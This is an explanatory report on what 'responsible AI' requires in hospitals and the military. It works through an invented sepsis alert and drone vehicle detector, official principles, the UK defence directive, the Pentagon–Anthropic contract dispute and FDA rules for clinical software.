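# Responsible AI in health care and defence: what the standards require and how to show they are met

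## Background: two example systems and the concepts needed to judge them

Responsible AI is artificial intelligence designed, built and used so that it meets stated duties and named people answer for the results. Official definitions differ from this one and from each other. Responsible AI matters especially in hospitals and armed forces, where a wrong output can kill someone, and both already use AI on a large scale. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) gives the maker's own count of 731 hospitals running its current model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports how widely the US Department of Defense uses its main AI software for intelligence and targeting.

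Two invented systems, one from each sector, make it easier to see what someone must ask before accepting such software.

### The sepsis alert and the drone tool

The sepsis alert reads pulse, temperature, blood results and age from the electronic record of every adult patient in a hospital. Every 15 minutes it computes a score from 0 to 100, and when the score passes a threshold it messages a nurse. The nurse examines the patient and a doctor decides on treatment. Wong and colleagues studied the alert's nearest real counterpart, version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, from the records company Epic Systems.

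The drone tool searches video from a drone and draws a box around anything that resembles a military vehicle. An analyst confirms or rejects each box. The tool cannot fire anything. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, describes the same arrangement in the Pentagon's software. It attributes the arrangement to a shortage of trained analysts in Iraq and Afghanistan, where cameras outnumbered them and some drones filmed around the clock with nobody watching. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition*, a 2024 account of US Army exercises with Maven, lists the steps between a confirmed box and a strike, which include locating the object, filtering down to lawful targets, ranking them and assigning them to firing units.

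Both systems learn from labelled examples rather than from an engineer's description of sepsis or a tank. For the alert, engineers take the records of past patients, mark which patients developed sepsis, and run a program that builds a long series of small decision trees (is the pulse above 110? is the patient over 65?), each correcting some of the errors left by the earlier trees. A hospital can then retune the model on its own past patients. The drone tool learns from pictures in which people have drawn the boxes. A program adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until the network's boxes match theirs. One such model might need 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that produced the software.

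Both models summarise patterns in old data and produce an output for any new input. A patient unlike anyone in the training records still gets a number between 0 and 100. The software may draw no box around a snow-covered tank, so the analyst sees the same screen as when there is no tank. No error message appears in either case, because the software has run as written.

Models can perform much worse when moved to a new region. According to Manson's figures, as reported in the review, models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan succeeded only 30% of the time in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. These figures are second-hand and the review doesn't define "success", but published experiments have also found a drop in performance. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and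 colleagues, 2025) attributes detectors' poorer results outside the region of their training pictures to differences in light, camera angle, road layout and vehicle types. Training the detectors on artificial pictures of the new region raised detection scores by 4 to 23%, which gives some idea of how much performance they had lost in the move.

*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight publicly available detectors on 3,316 video frames from military sites in France and Norway. None scored above 10% average precision on small objects seen from the air. Average precision is higher when a detector finds more of the objects, draws fewer false boxes and fits its boxes more tightly. It is a harsh measure, since some boxes lost marks for leaving out a tank's gun barrel, which would hardly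 matter to an analyst. These detectors had also been trained on civilian images, so a purpose-built tool should do better. The team likewise concluded that training on images from the right setting is still crucial.

False alerts and missed cases usually harm different people. A false sepsis alert may bring one patient needless tests and antibiotics, but much of the harm falls on the other patients on the ward, because the alert takes up nurses' attention. Wong and colleagues followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems and set each threshold so that the alert caught 60% of sepsis cases. Only 13 to 26% of the flagged patients then had sepsis. The low end came from the University of Michigan, where about 41 in every 1,000 patients in the analysis developed sepsis. The alert flagged about 25 of those 41 and missed 16, and it also flagged about 163 of the 959 patients without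 sepsis. Wong and colleagues counted each patient once. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a worse result for the same model when each score is counted separately, with roughly 24 false alerts for every true one.

A missed case of sepsis harms the patient by delaying treatment for hours, though the effect of that delay is hard to measure. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a 2026 review, cites a study of a different alert at five hospitals. Patients whose clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours had a death rate 3.3 percentage points lower, after adjustment. The study did not randomise how quickly clinicians responded, so other differences between the patients may explain part of the gap.

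When the drone tool misses a vehicle, the people harmed are the soldiers or civilians its occupants go on to attack. A false alarm endangers whoever is inside. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a strike in Syria in 2019, during the US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven's software detected a vehicle that US personnel had overlooked, and the ground commander called in an attack. The three men in it were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. Two died and the third lost an arm. The US military rejected the survivor's claim. The fatal mistake was to treat the vehicle as a threat, so a detector that identified vehicles perfectly could still lead to a strike like this one.

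### Four senses of "responsible"

The question of who was responsible for those deaths has several answers because "responsible" has several meanings. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four, following the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart.

Causal responsibility means being a cause of the outcome, though not necessarily the main one. Porter and colleagues use a test from legal theory: something is a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together sufficed for the result. Role responsibility means holding a task or duty that comes with a position, such as a nurse's duty to check on patients. Moral responsibility, in the sense that matters after an accident, means being open to blame. A person is open to blame only if they caused the outcome, could have chosen otherwise, could reasonably have foreseen what would follow, and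 fell short of a duty or of the care people expect of one another. Legal liability means that a court can punish the person or make them pay. To prove negligence in common-law countries, the claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm was of a kind the duty covers.

Suppose a patient's score stays low while sepsis sets in. The nurse, seeing no alert, checks on the patient four hours late. The patient dies, though earlier antibiotics would have worked. Now consider the sentence "The sepsis alert was responsible for the patient's death."

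| Sense | What the sentence then claims | True or false |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | The alert's silence was one cause of the death | True |
| Role | The alert had a duty to protect the patient | False: software can have a task, such as flagging sepsis, but owes nobody a duty |
| Moral | The alert deserves blame | False: it could not choose to do otherwise |
| Legal | A court could hold the alert liable | False: no legal system treats AI software as a person |

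Put "the hospital" in place of "the alert" and all four claims might be true, depending on what the hospital knew and did.

Porter and colleagues treat causing harm as necessary but not sufficient for blame and for liability. *What's my role?* (2024) points out a legal exception, since an employer can be liable for an employee's wrong without having contributed to the harm. Some lists add a fifth sense of responsibility. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), on military teams of people and machines, includes "virtue responsibility", meaning how trustworthy a person or organisation is. Cases are harder when a system causes harm and no person seems fairly answerable. Philosophers call these cases responsibility gaps.

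### Principles, laws, guidance, standards and assurance

Duties reach the makers and users of a system through several kinds of document, and people often confuse them.

A principle states an aim. For example, one of the five principles in the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) is that AI should work in a robust, secure and safe way. An inspector could not fail a hospital on that principle alone. A law creates duties that courts or regulators can enforce. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires makers of high-risk systems to assess them against its requirements before release.

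Official guidance explains how an authority expects people in a given field to act, and ignoring it does not by itself break the law. Ireland's Health Information and Quality Authority (HIQA) is preparing guidance on AI because it thinks care services need more specific direction than the AI Act gives them. HIQA's *Evidence review to inform the development of National Guidance* (2026) drew 12 themes from 55 sources, including responsibility. Defence has rules that fall between guidance and law. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) is a directive, so it binds the ministry's own people as an order does, but Parliament did not pass it.

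A technical standard is an agreed way of doing or measuring something. Committees of experts write standards under bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and following them is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Standards differ in what they specify. For the sepsis alert, one might define a case of sepsis, another might set out how to measure the share of cases the alert catches, a third might specify who in the hospital must review that figure, and a fourth might set the lowest acceptable figure. Only the fourth sets a minimum level of performance, so a hospital could follow the first three and still use an alert that misses too many cases.

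Assurance is the work of producing and checking evidence that a system has the properties its makers claim. The UK government divides it into measuring, evaluating and communicating, and says that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". That is a little strong, since a hospital can learn a great deal from its own figures. But standards do help with comparison. Wong and colleagues could compare four health systems because they applied one published definition of sepsis to all of them. An assurance case is the written argument that ties such evidence to a conclusion.

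### Intended use, operating conditions and risk

Evidence about a system applies only to a particular use under particular conditions. The intended use is the maker's statement of what the system is for, who should use it, and on whom or what. If the sepsis alert is intended to prompt nurses to examine adult inpatients, evidence for that use does not show that the alert works for children or that a low score can be used to decide who can go home. The drone tool is intended to mark possible military vehicles for an analyst to check, so evidence for that use does not show that the tool can be used to choose what to strike.

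The operational design domain is the set of conditions (place, time, inputs, users) in which a system is designed to work. For the drone tool, it might specify daylight, a maximum altitude and no snow on the ground. For its sepsis model, Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, because those scores vary too much. At the four health systems, 10 to 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria within that hour and without a blood count. The limit is sensible, but it leaves many of the patients who arrive already septic without a usable score.

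The risk terms used here come from ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, which also covers software (ISO, 2019). It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the probability and severity of that harm. Residual risk is what remains once controls are in place. These terms fit AI slightly awkwardly, because both example systems produce only information. The standard lists incorrect information as an example of a hazard, but the Johner Institute's *hazard and hazardous situation* objects that a wrong display harms no one directly. Harm comes through a chain of events. A low score leads a nurse to wait, the antibiotics come late, and an organ fails. A box around a farm truck leads an analyst to confirm it and a commander to act. Controls can interrupt either chain at several points.

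The alert at Michigan missed 16 septic patients per 1,000. If nurses also screened every patient by hand each shift and caught half of those, both checks would still miss eight. The residual risk from misses is the chance that these patients come to harm, combined with the severity of that harm.

No calculation can settle whether eight is acceptable. Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, defines AI safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI, and argues that "unacceptable" is a social judgement in which the people exposed to the risk, or representatives they trust, should take part. The answer also depends on the alternative. *The UK's AI Principles*, part of a discussion kit for British defence projects, has teams ask how a system might fail, whom the failure would affect, and what would happen if nobody used the system. On intended use, Habli warns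 that nobody can say how likely a system is to cause harm when its purpose is vague.

### Where medicine and defence agree and where they part

Both sectors were managing equipment that can kill long before machine learning, so they already have the habit of asking what could go wrong. Doctors owe duties to their patients, and officers have duties under the law of armed conflict. Device makers have ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 4* (2024) sets out the ministry's policy on risk assessments and safety cases, which are assurance cases about safety.

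They differ in their aims. Medicine aims to avoid harm, and when it harms a patient on purpose, as with the surgeon's incision in Habli's example, that patient is meant to benefit. In an air strike, one person is harmed and others benefit. The test for the drone tool therefore has to concern who dies and on what grounds, not whether the tool causes injury, since a correct box may lead to a death that the commander intends.

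Unlike the sepsis alert, the drone tool also has to work against an opponent who is trying to evade it. A tank crew can use camouflage, park among civilian trucks or wait for bad weather, and any of these may take the tool outside its operational design domain.

Unlike the men driving home from the olive press, patients can ask questions and can consent to treatment or refuse it. Consent is not always required for research on patients, however. The ethics boards for the study by Wong and colleagues waived it because the research carried minimal risk.

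Health care and defence differ most in what outsiders can see. Medical researchers publish trials and name the product. In a published test by outside researchers on 38,455 hospitalisations, a widely used sepsis model caught only a third of the cases. Epic's first version did poorly in several such tests, and in 2022 the company released a revised model that addressed criticisms of the method. Little of this is possible in defence. Only the project's partners can access the images that Liezenga and colleagues used. According to *Supporting Resources*, from the same discussion kit, the second part of the British directive, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not available to the public. Shabibi (2026) notes in *Maven's dawn* that the number of US strikes in Iraq and Syria that Maven's algorithms aided remains classified. Some of this secrecy is hard to avoid, since an enemy who knew that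 a detector failed in snow would move when it snowed. It is less clear why military secrecy required the Pentagon to withhold the results of its second review of the 2019 strike, which it opened after an investigation by the broadcaster NPR.

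## Fixing a definition that a system can fail

Anyone deciding whether to accept the sepsis alert or the drone tool needs a definition of "responsible" that some systems fail. One way to check a definition is to ask whether two competent inspectors with the same evidence could both conclude that the system fails. Most official definitions do badly on this check. Some use words like "appropriate" without saying who decides what is appropriate. Others describe only what an organisation should do, not the system itself.

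### The official lists

Five lists of principles matter most here. The Pentagon, the UK Ministry of Defence, NATO and the World Health Organization (WHO) each wrote one. The fifth comes from FUTURE-AI, a group of 117 experts from 50 countries that published a consensus guideline on medical AI in 2025.

| Body | Principles |
|---|---|
| Pentagon (2020) | Responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable, governable |
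| NATO (2021) | Lawfulness; responsibility and accountability; explainability and traceability; reliability; governability; bias mitigation |
| WHO (2021) | Autonomy; well-being, safety and the public interest; transparency and explainability; responsibility and accountability; inclusiveness and equity; responsiveness and sustainability |
| UK Ministry of Defence (2022) | Human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, reliability |
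| FUTURE-AI (2025) | Fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness, explainability |

The headings are similar, but the wording under them differs. The Pentagon's "reliable" principle requires its AI to have explicit, well-defined uses and to be tested for safety, security and effectiveness within those uses. A drone tool with no written statement of its use fails, but one with a statement and test results passes however poor the results are, because the principle sets no minimum. NATO's version is nearly the same but also refers to established certification procedures.

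"Governable" is a better definition because it requires, among other things, that people can switch off a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways, and an inspector can test the switch. "Equitable" requires only deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias, so a team can comply even if its steps don't work. "Responsible" requires staff to exercise appropriate judgement and care, but sets no standard for the software.

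The Pentagon's next two documents moved further from requirements that a system itself could fail. In May 2021 the deputy secretary of defense set out six tenets: governance, warfighter trust, the product and acquisition lifecycle, requirements validation, a responsible AI ecosystem, and the AI workforce. The 2022 *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway* then divided the work into 64 "lines of effort". GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the audit office of the US Congress, cites appointing or hiring people to lead on responsible AI as one that the Pentagon's component organisations completed early. That is a task for an organisation, so a system such as a vehicle detector cannot fail it.

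This makes some official claims hard to check. *Responsible AI*, a web page from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), states that the Pentagon does not develop or deploy AI unless it is "aligned" with the 2020 principles. That could be true of every system the Pentagon owns, but an outsider would need to know what would count as misaligned to check it.

The WHO's headings are broader still, and the heading alone is not enough to show that the sepsis alert fails to promote well-being. Beneath it, the WHO adds that designers should meet regulators' requirements for safety, accuracy and efficacy in well-defined uses. In effect, the WHO uses the medical regulator's pass mark, where there is one. FUTURE-AI's guideline turns its six principles into 30 practices, such as testing a model on data from other sites, checking that it works at the hospital that will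 use it, and logging its use. A team that kept no log has plainly failed. But the practices set no general minimum score, so a hospital still has to decide how good the results must be.

### The British answer: how a system does something

The UK Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive comes closer to a usable test. It separates what staff "must" do from what they "should" do. For reliability, a project team must set performance targets for the conditions of use and demonstrate that the system meets them, with confidence that matches the risk of failure. If the AI replaces software or a person, the team must consider whether the old targets are still acceptable. The team must also define and demonstrate how the system responds to inputs that fall outside its design but can reasonably be expected. Snow is one such input for the drone tool, so an inspector could fail the tool if the team hasn't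 shown what it does in snow.

"Understanding" is a less strict principle. The ministry accepts that people may be unable to explain an individual output of a neural network, and it relies on tests of overall performance instead. A system that passes on reliability has therefore already met much of the requirement for understanding.

The directive's central idea is dependability, meaning how far a user can rely on a system to operate safely, securely and correctly in a given context. The ministry provides no scale for it. The confidence people have established in the system must match how much they rely on it, and the risk owner judges whether the evidence is good enough. The same drone tool could therefore pass in one unit and fail in another. Modest evidence may be enough if analysts watch all the video and use the tool's boxes as a second check. But if they look only at frames that contain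 a box, nobody will see a tank that the tool misses, so the same evidence is not enough.

The UK Ministry of Defence also declines to list acceptable and unacceptable systems. It holds that compliance depends on how a system does something, not on what it does. The reasoning goes back to *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), a ministry policy statement that compares AI to electricity. People planning a major system first decide what it should achieve, and engineers then deal with electrical safety through design, manufacture and use. Nobody starts by asking whether using electricity makes the project irresponsible. The ministry adds that limits fixed early would probably be arbitrary and soon out of date.

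This makes some sense, because one detector could mark vehicles for an analyst or steer a missile, and the controls around it make most of the difference. But the rule also means that hardly any idea fails on paper. The ministry concedes that some concept might be intrinsically impossible to deliver responsibly, but thinks it much more likely that a responsible way exists. It does require in advance any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets to have "context-appropriate human involvement". Even that involvement can mean setting the weapon's limits beforehand, since a ship's defences against hypersonic missiles may have to fire faster than a person can react.

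The rule is poorly suited to handling objections to a system's purpose. For example, someone who thinks a government should not track all its citizens will still object even if the tracking is accurate and well supervised.

Breaking a "must" does not necessarily stop a project. The directive's cover note describes the directive as in many ways an "aiming point", and asks teams that cannot yet comply to understand the risk and plan how to comply. The firmest failure condition applies to systems in operation. If one behaves outside its acceptable bounds, the ministry's staff must take it out of use until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

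### A scholarly definition and its gap

*Responsible Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Herrera-Poyatos, Del Ser and colleagues, 2025) defines a responsible AI system as one that ensures auditability and accountability during its design, development and use, according to its specifications and the regulation of the domain where it will be used. Auditability means that someone can check the system against the rules. Accountability means establishing, after that check, who is liable for decisions based on the system's output. The definition separates responsible AI from "trustworthy AI", a wider term that also covers technical qualities such as robustness, explainability and fairness.

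A system can fail this definition. If the maker of the sepsis alert kept no record of which patients' data went into the model, nobody could audit it, and in the European Union the maker would also break the rules for high-risk systems.

The drone tool is a harder case. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues build their account on the EU's AI Act, which does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes. The law of armed conflict applies, but it governs attacks and contains little about training data or error rates. The armed forces write most of the detailed rules for themselves. Where there is little regulation, the definition relies on the specification, which the developer and the customer write. They could specify a detector that finds 30% of vehicles, document everything, name a responsible officer and meet the definition in full. Any definition that refers to "stated duties"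 has the same gap, because whoever states the duties can state very few.

*A Responsible Artificial Intelligence Framework for Groundwater Modeling* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adopts the same definition in a field where research on responsible AI is scarce. It adds six principles of its own, including technical robustness and sustainability, and compares two kinds of neural network for predicting water levels in a Chinese river basin. One was more accurate, robust and interpretable than the other, but a water authority cannot tell from that ranking whether either model is good enough to use.

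Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues set one requirement that needs no regulator. A responsible system should recognise inputs unlike anything in its training data, then either warn the user or decline to answer. Both example systems fail this requirement because neither gives any sign that an input is unfamiliar.

### Opposite requirements: the Pentagon and Anthropic

In January 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued a new AI strategy for the Pentagon, which the current administration calls the Department of War. In a paragraph on "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'", the Department of War (2026) rules out models whose ideological "tuning" interferes with truthful answers, and requires models free from usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. Hegseth gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

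The two inspectors could easily check the second requirement, since they need only read the contract. It is the easiest of the official definitions to fail, but it tests the terms of sale rather than how well the system works. A drone tool that finds nearly all tanks would fail if its licence barred the army from using it to choose targets, while a tool without that restriction would pass even if it missed half of them.

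Hegseth did not withdraw the 2020 principles. He ordered the CDAO to bring existing AI guidance into line with the strategy, and GAO still describes responsible AI at the Pentagon as the approach that puts those principles into practice. But the strategy lists testing and certification policies among possible "blockers" and creates a monthly board that can waive requirements not set by statute. The 2020 principles come from a memorandum, so the board could presumably waive requirements based on them. Congress, however, has added a requirement that the board cannot waive. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a paper by a US Navy engineering officer, describes a provision in the latest defence authorisation act for a team to write department-wide standards for the performance, testing and ethical use of AI models.

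The "any lawful use" clause was already at the centre of a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. The company agreed to drop most of them but kept those two.

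The Pentagon's main reason is that it will not let any company dictate how it makes operational decisions, as its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in remarks that Common Dreams reported. Parnell also said that agreeing to all lawful purposes would keep Anthropic from jeopardising operations and putting troops at risk. At a meeting in February, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon.

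Anthropic gave a different reason for each limit. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, wrote that military decisions belong to the military, but that today's most advanced AI is not reliable enough to select and engage targets with no person involved. He acknowledged that such weapons might one day be critical, and said the Pentagon had not accepted an offer of joint research on reliability. On surveillance, he objected to what the law allows. Agencies can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a contract for "any lawful use" would let them use AI to assemble those records into a picture of anyone's life.

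Amodei's statement sets conditions for responsible supply that are the opposite of Hegseth's, although it does not use the word "responsible". No contract can meet both sets of conditions, because Anthropic requires the two limits and the Pentagon requires a contract without them.

A test could in principle settle part of this dispute. If the two sides had agreed on an acceptable error rate, and on where and how to measure it, the limit on autonomous weapons could have lapsed once a system met that rate. A test would not resolve the objection to surveillance, because a more accurate system would make the problem worse. That objection concerns what the system does, and the British rule makes little allowance for objections of that kind.

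Anthropic's terms are partly comparable to the intended use that the maker of a sepsis alert states, which nobody regards as a veto over doctors. But doctors in the United States can generally use a device outside its stated purpose if they judge it right for the patient, and they are then responsible for the choice. Anthropic's terms gave officers no such discretion on the two points.

When Anthropic refused to give way, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might expose the government to spying or sabotage. The company sued in two courts because the Pentagon relied on two statutes. In August 2026 the California court ruled that the designation it was reviewing was unlawful. The judge found that Anthropic has no access to Claude once the model is inside a national security system, that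 the company's limits were purely contractual, and that the government had retaliated against the company for its criticism. The judge also noted that the Pentagon is free to choose another supplier.

A federal appeals court in Washington then ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the other statute. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" the company might alter Claude to stop it performing functions the Pentagon considered authorised. At the hearing in May, two of the judges had also said that AI models are unpredictable, and one called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the California judge noted that the government had conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other black-box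 model. If so, the Pentagon's distrust of the company sets Anthropic apart, and the two courts disagreed over whether that distrust was a lawful ground for the label.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would grant it, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it on defence work. Neither court had to decide which side's idea of responsible AI was better.

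### From principle to requirement

A system can fail a principle once someone has specified six things: the property, the setting, the measure, the threshold, the evidence and the person who accepts the result. Most of these are already in the British directive, scattered over several pages. The table specifies all six for one principle on each example system, using invented numbers.

| Blank | "Reliable", for the sepsis alert | "Traceable", for the drone tool |
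|---|---|---|
| Property | Catches most sepsis without swamping nurses with false alerts | An investigator can reconstruct how any confirmed box came about |
| Setting | Adult inpatients at this hospital | Every flight in the approved conditions, including when the radio link drops |
| Measure | Share of septic patients flagged, and share of flagged patients who have sepsis, counting each patient once | Share of confirmed boxes with a full record: video frame, score, model version, its training data, analyst and time |
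| Threshold | At least 60% and at least 20% | All of a random sample of 200 |
| Evidence | Three months of running the alert without showing it to nurses, checked against patients' records | Someone outside the unit draws the sample and rebuilds each record |
| Who accepts | The chief medical officer, by name | The commander of the analysts' unit, by name |

The 20% comes from a decision about nurses' time. Suppose the hospital decides that nurses can manage four fruitless examinations for each case of sepsis they find, so at least one alert in five must be right. The model fails at the University of Michigan, where 13% of the patients flagged by the real alert had sepsis, because nurses would make more than six fruitless examinations for each case. The same model passes at the health system with the best figure, 26%.

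The unit of counting matters just as much. If the hospital counts each score instead of each patient, only about 4% of the real model's alerts are right, and the model fails by a wide margin. If the requirement said only "20% of alerts must be correct", the vendor and the hospital could use different counts and both be right.

The threshold for the drone tool is stricter because a missing record could be the one an investigator needs. A sample of 200 gives reasonable assurance because, if the tool lost 2% of its records, fewer than one in fifty such samples would have none missing.

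A definition of "traceable" must also specify how far the record extends. After a strike like the one on the farm labourers in Syria, the record in the table would show the detection and the analyst who confirmed it, but not why anyone took the vehicle for a threat. If investigators also need that reason, the requirement has to cover the commander's decision, which is not a property of the software.

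A principle usually needs more than one requirement. The Pentagon's definition of "traceable" also requires relevant staff to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, which the table leaves out. That needs its own line, perhaps a test of whether analysts can say in which conditions the tool misses vehicles. The UK ministry divides "reliability" into correct operation, robustness to unexpected inputs, and security, so that principle needs at least three requirements.

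Filling in the blanks shows that a requirement is testable, but does not show that it is a good one. Hegseth's clause fits the table. The property is freedom from a supplier's limits on lawful use, the setting is every contract for AI services, and the evidence is the contract's text. Anyone can check whether a contract meets the requirement, even if they think it is the wrong thing to require.

### The worry about box-ticking

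People who work with such requirements often object that precision makes things worse, because once a number exists, teams work to meet it and stop thinking about patients or civilians. The Pentagon's 2022 pathway, as Courtney quotes it, warns that nobody can achieve responsible AI through "a final check-in-the-box before fielding".

For example, an alert that fires only when a patient is already gravely ill could meet both thresholds in the sepsis requirement, because such patients are easy to identify. But it would help almost nobody, because by then the nurse has called a doctor.

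But the same alert would also have passed under a vague definition, and the people who objected would have had no specific requirement to cite. When a requirement is precise and written down, people can usually see and repair its flaws. Here, a critic can name what is missing, and the hospital can add a third measure: the share of septic patients whom the alert flags before staff have begun treatment.

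Vagueness also creates extra work. Courtney reports that each US armed service sets its own threshold for how much evidence an AI system needs. If the air force certifies a model that predicts faults in aircraft engines and the navy wants to adapt it for ships' turbines, the navy's testers evaluate it from scratch and have no obligation to read the air force's case. Some of that work is necessary because a ship is a different setting, but the rest is needed only because the services have no shared statement of how much evidence is enough.

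The objection is stronger for some principles than for others. A few measures can cover most of what people mean by "reliable", but the WHO's principle of autonomy is harder to measure. A hospital can require staff to tell patients about the alert and record any objection, and a patient could still have no real say. The person who accepts the system has to judge whether patients have enough say, and should write down the reasons so that others can dispute them.

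## Rating the risk and finding who must approve

Regulators and defence ministries sort AI systems by risk, and the rating determines who else must approve a system and how much evidence they will expect. A chief medical officer may therefore need someone else's approval to switch on a sepsis alert, as may a unit commander who wants to adopt a drone tool. The rating depends heavily on intended use, so two tools with the same code can need different approvers. The maker or the project team usually proposes the first rating, and usually wants it to be low.

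### When software is a medical device in the United States

US law treats a product as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, among other purposes. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts devices into class I (low risk), class II (moderate) and class III (high). Makers can sell most class I devices without a review. For class II, they must usually show the FDA that the device is about as safe and effective as one already on the market. Class III devices generally need full approval, which takes longer and requires more evidence.

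In 2016 Congress removed some software for clinicians from the definition of a device. The FDA explains how it reads that law in guidance it last reissued on 29 January 2026, which a consultancy has transcribed as Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). Software falls outside the definition only if it meets all four of these criteria:

- It does not analyse medical images, raw signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a continuous heart trace.
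- It works from medical information, such as a single blood pressure reading or a published treatment guideline.
- It gives a health professional recommendations to consider, not a specific diagnosis or instruction.
- It lets the professional check the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The sepsis alert is a device. In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a March town hall, FDA officials discuss the guidance's example of software that detects a life-threatening condition "such as stroke or sepsis" and alerts a clinician. The FDA counts this software as a device because the alarm amounts to a specific diagnosis and the clinician has too little time to check the reasoning behind it. The agency thinks people rely more on automated suggestions when they have to act urgently.

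The alert's inputs may also make it a device. The FDA treats one pulse reading as medical information but repeated readings as a pattern. It counts software that analyses hourly pulse and oxygen readings from a patient's record as a device, partly because those readings form a pattern. The example alert probably analyses a pattern if it compares readings over time, but not if it uses only the latest ones.

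Class II is the most likely classification. In 2024 the FDA assigned it to Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, the first AI tool the agency authorised for diagnosing sepsis.

Small changes to the alert give different answers:

| Version | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Messages a nurse when the score passes a threshold | Device | Alarm for a life-threatening condition |
| Shows a doctor the patient's risk of sepsis in the three months after discharge, with the reasons | Device, but the FDA probably won't enforce its rules | One specific output, but time to check it |
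| Sends that three-month score to the patient instead | Device | The user is not a health professional |
| Adds a continuous heart trace to the three-month score | Device | Analyses a pattern |
| Offers a doctor the standard orders for admission to intensive care | Not a device, if the doctor can check the basis | Options taken from clinical guidelines |

The second row relies on a policy the FDA introduced in January. If only one recommendation is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA says it will not enforce the rules for devices. The software is still legally a device, and the agency could change the policy without asking Congress.

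In the FDA's own examples, oversight depends mostly on urgency. The agency will not oversee a tool that predicts a patient's future risk of a heart attack or similar event, but it will oversee the same tool if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours. It makes the same distinction between tools that sort patients with chronic back pain and tools that sort patients whose back pain follows an injury.

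However, officials at the town hall declined to make 24 hours a fixed limit. They also said that software isn't a device merely because it sounds an alarm or is used on an acute ward. A maker could therefore remove the alarm, show the same sepsis score in a column of the ward's patient list, and argue that the tool now only provides information. The argument is weak, since the nurse's decision is just as urgent. But the maker could make it in good faith, and can ask the FDA for a formal answer before selling the tool.

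### The FDA's grid for generative AI

The sepsis alert produces a number, but generative AI produces text in reply to almost any question, so its intended use is much harder to define. If the alert's maker added a chatbot that read the patient's notes and answered the nurse's questions, the nurse might first ask what a high lactate level means and later ask whether to wait for the doctor.

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on such products. The agency's web page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, says it is not draft guidance and changes no policy. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), an alert from the law firm Covington, says formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance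 followed years later.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) rates each function on two axes. The first is what the function does, which has four levels: giving information without directing anyone, directing an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting with full autonomy. The second is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

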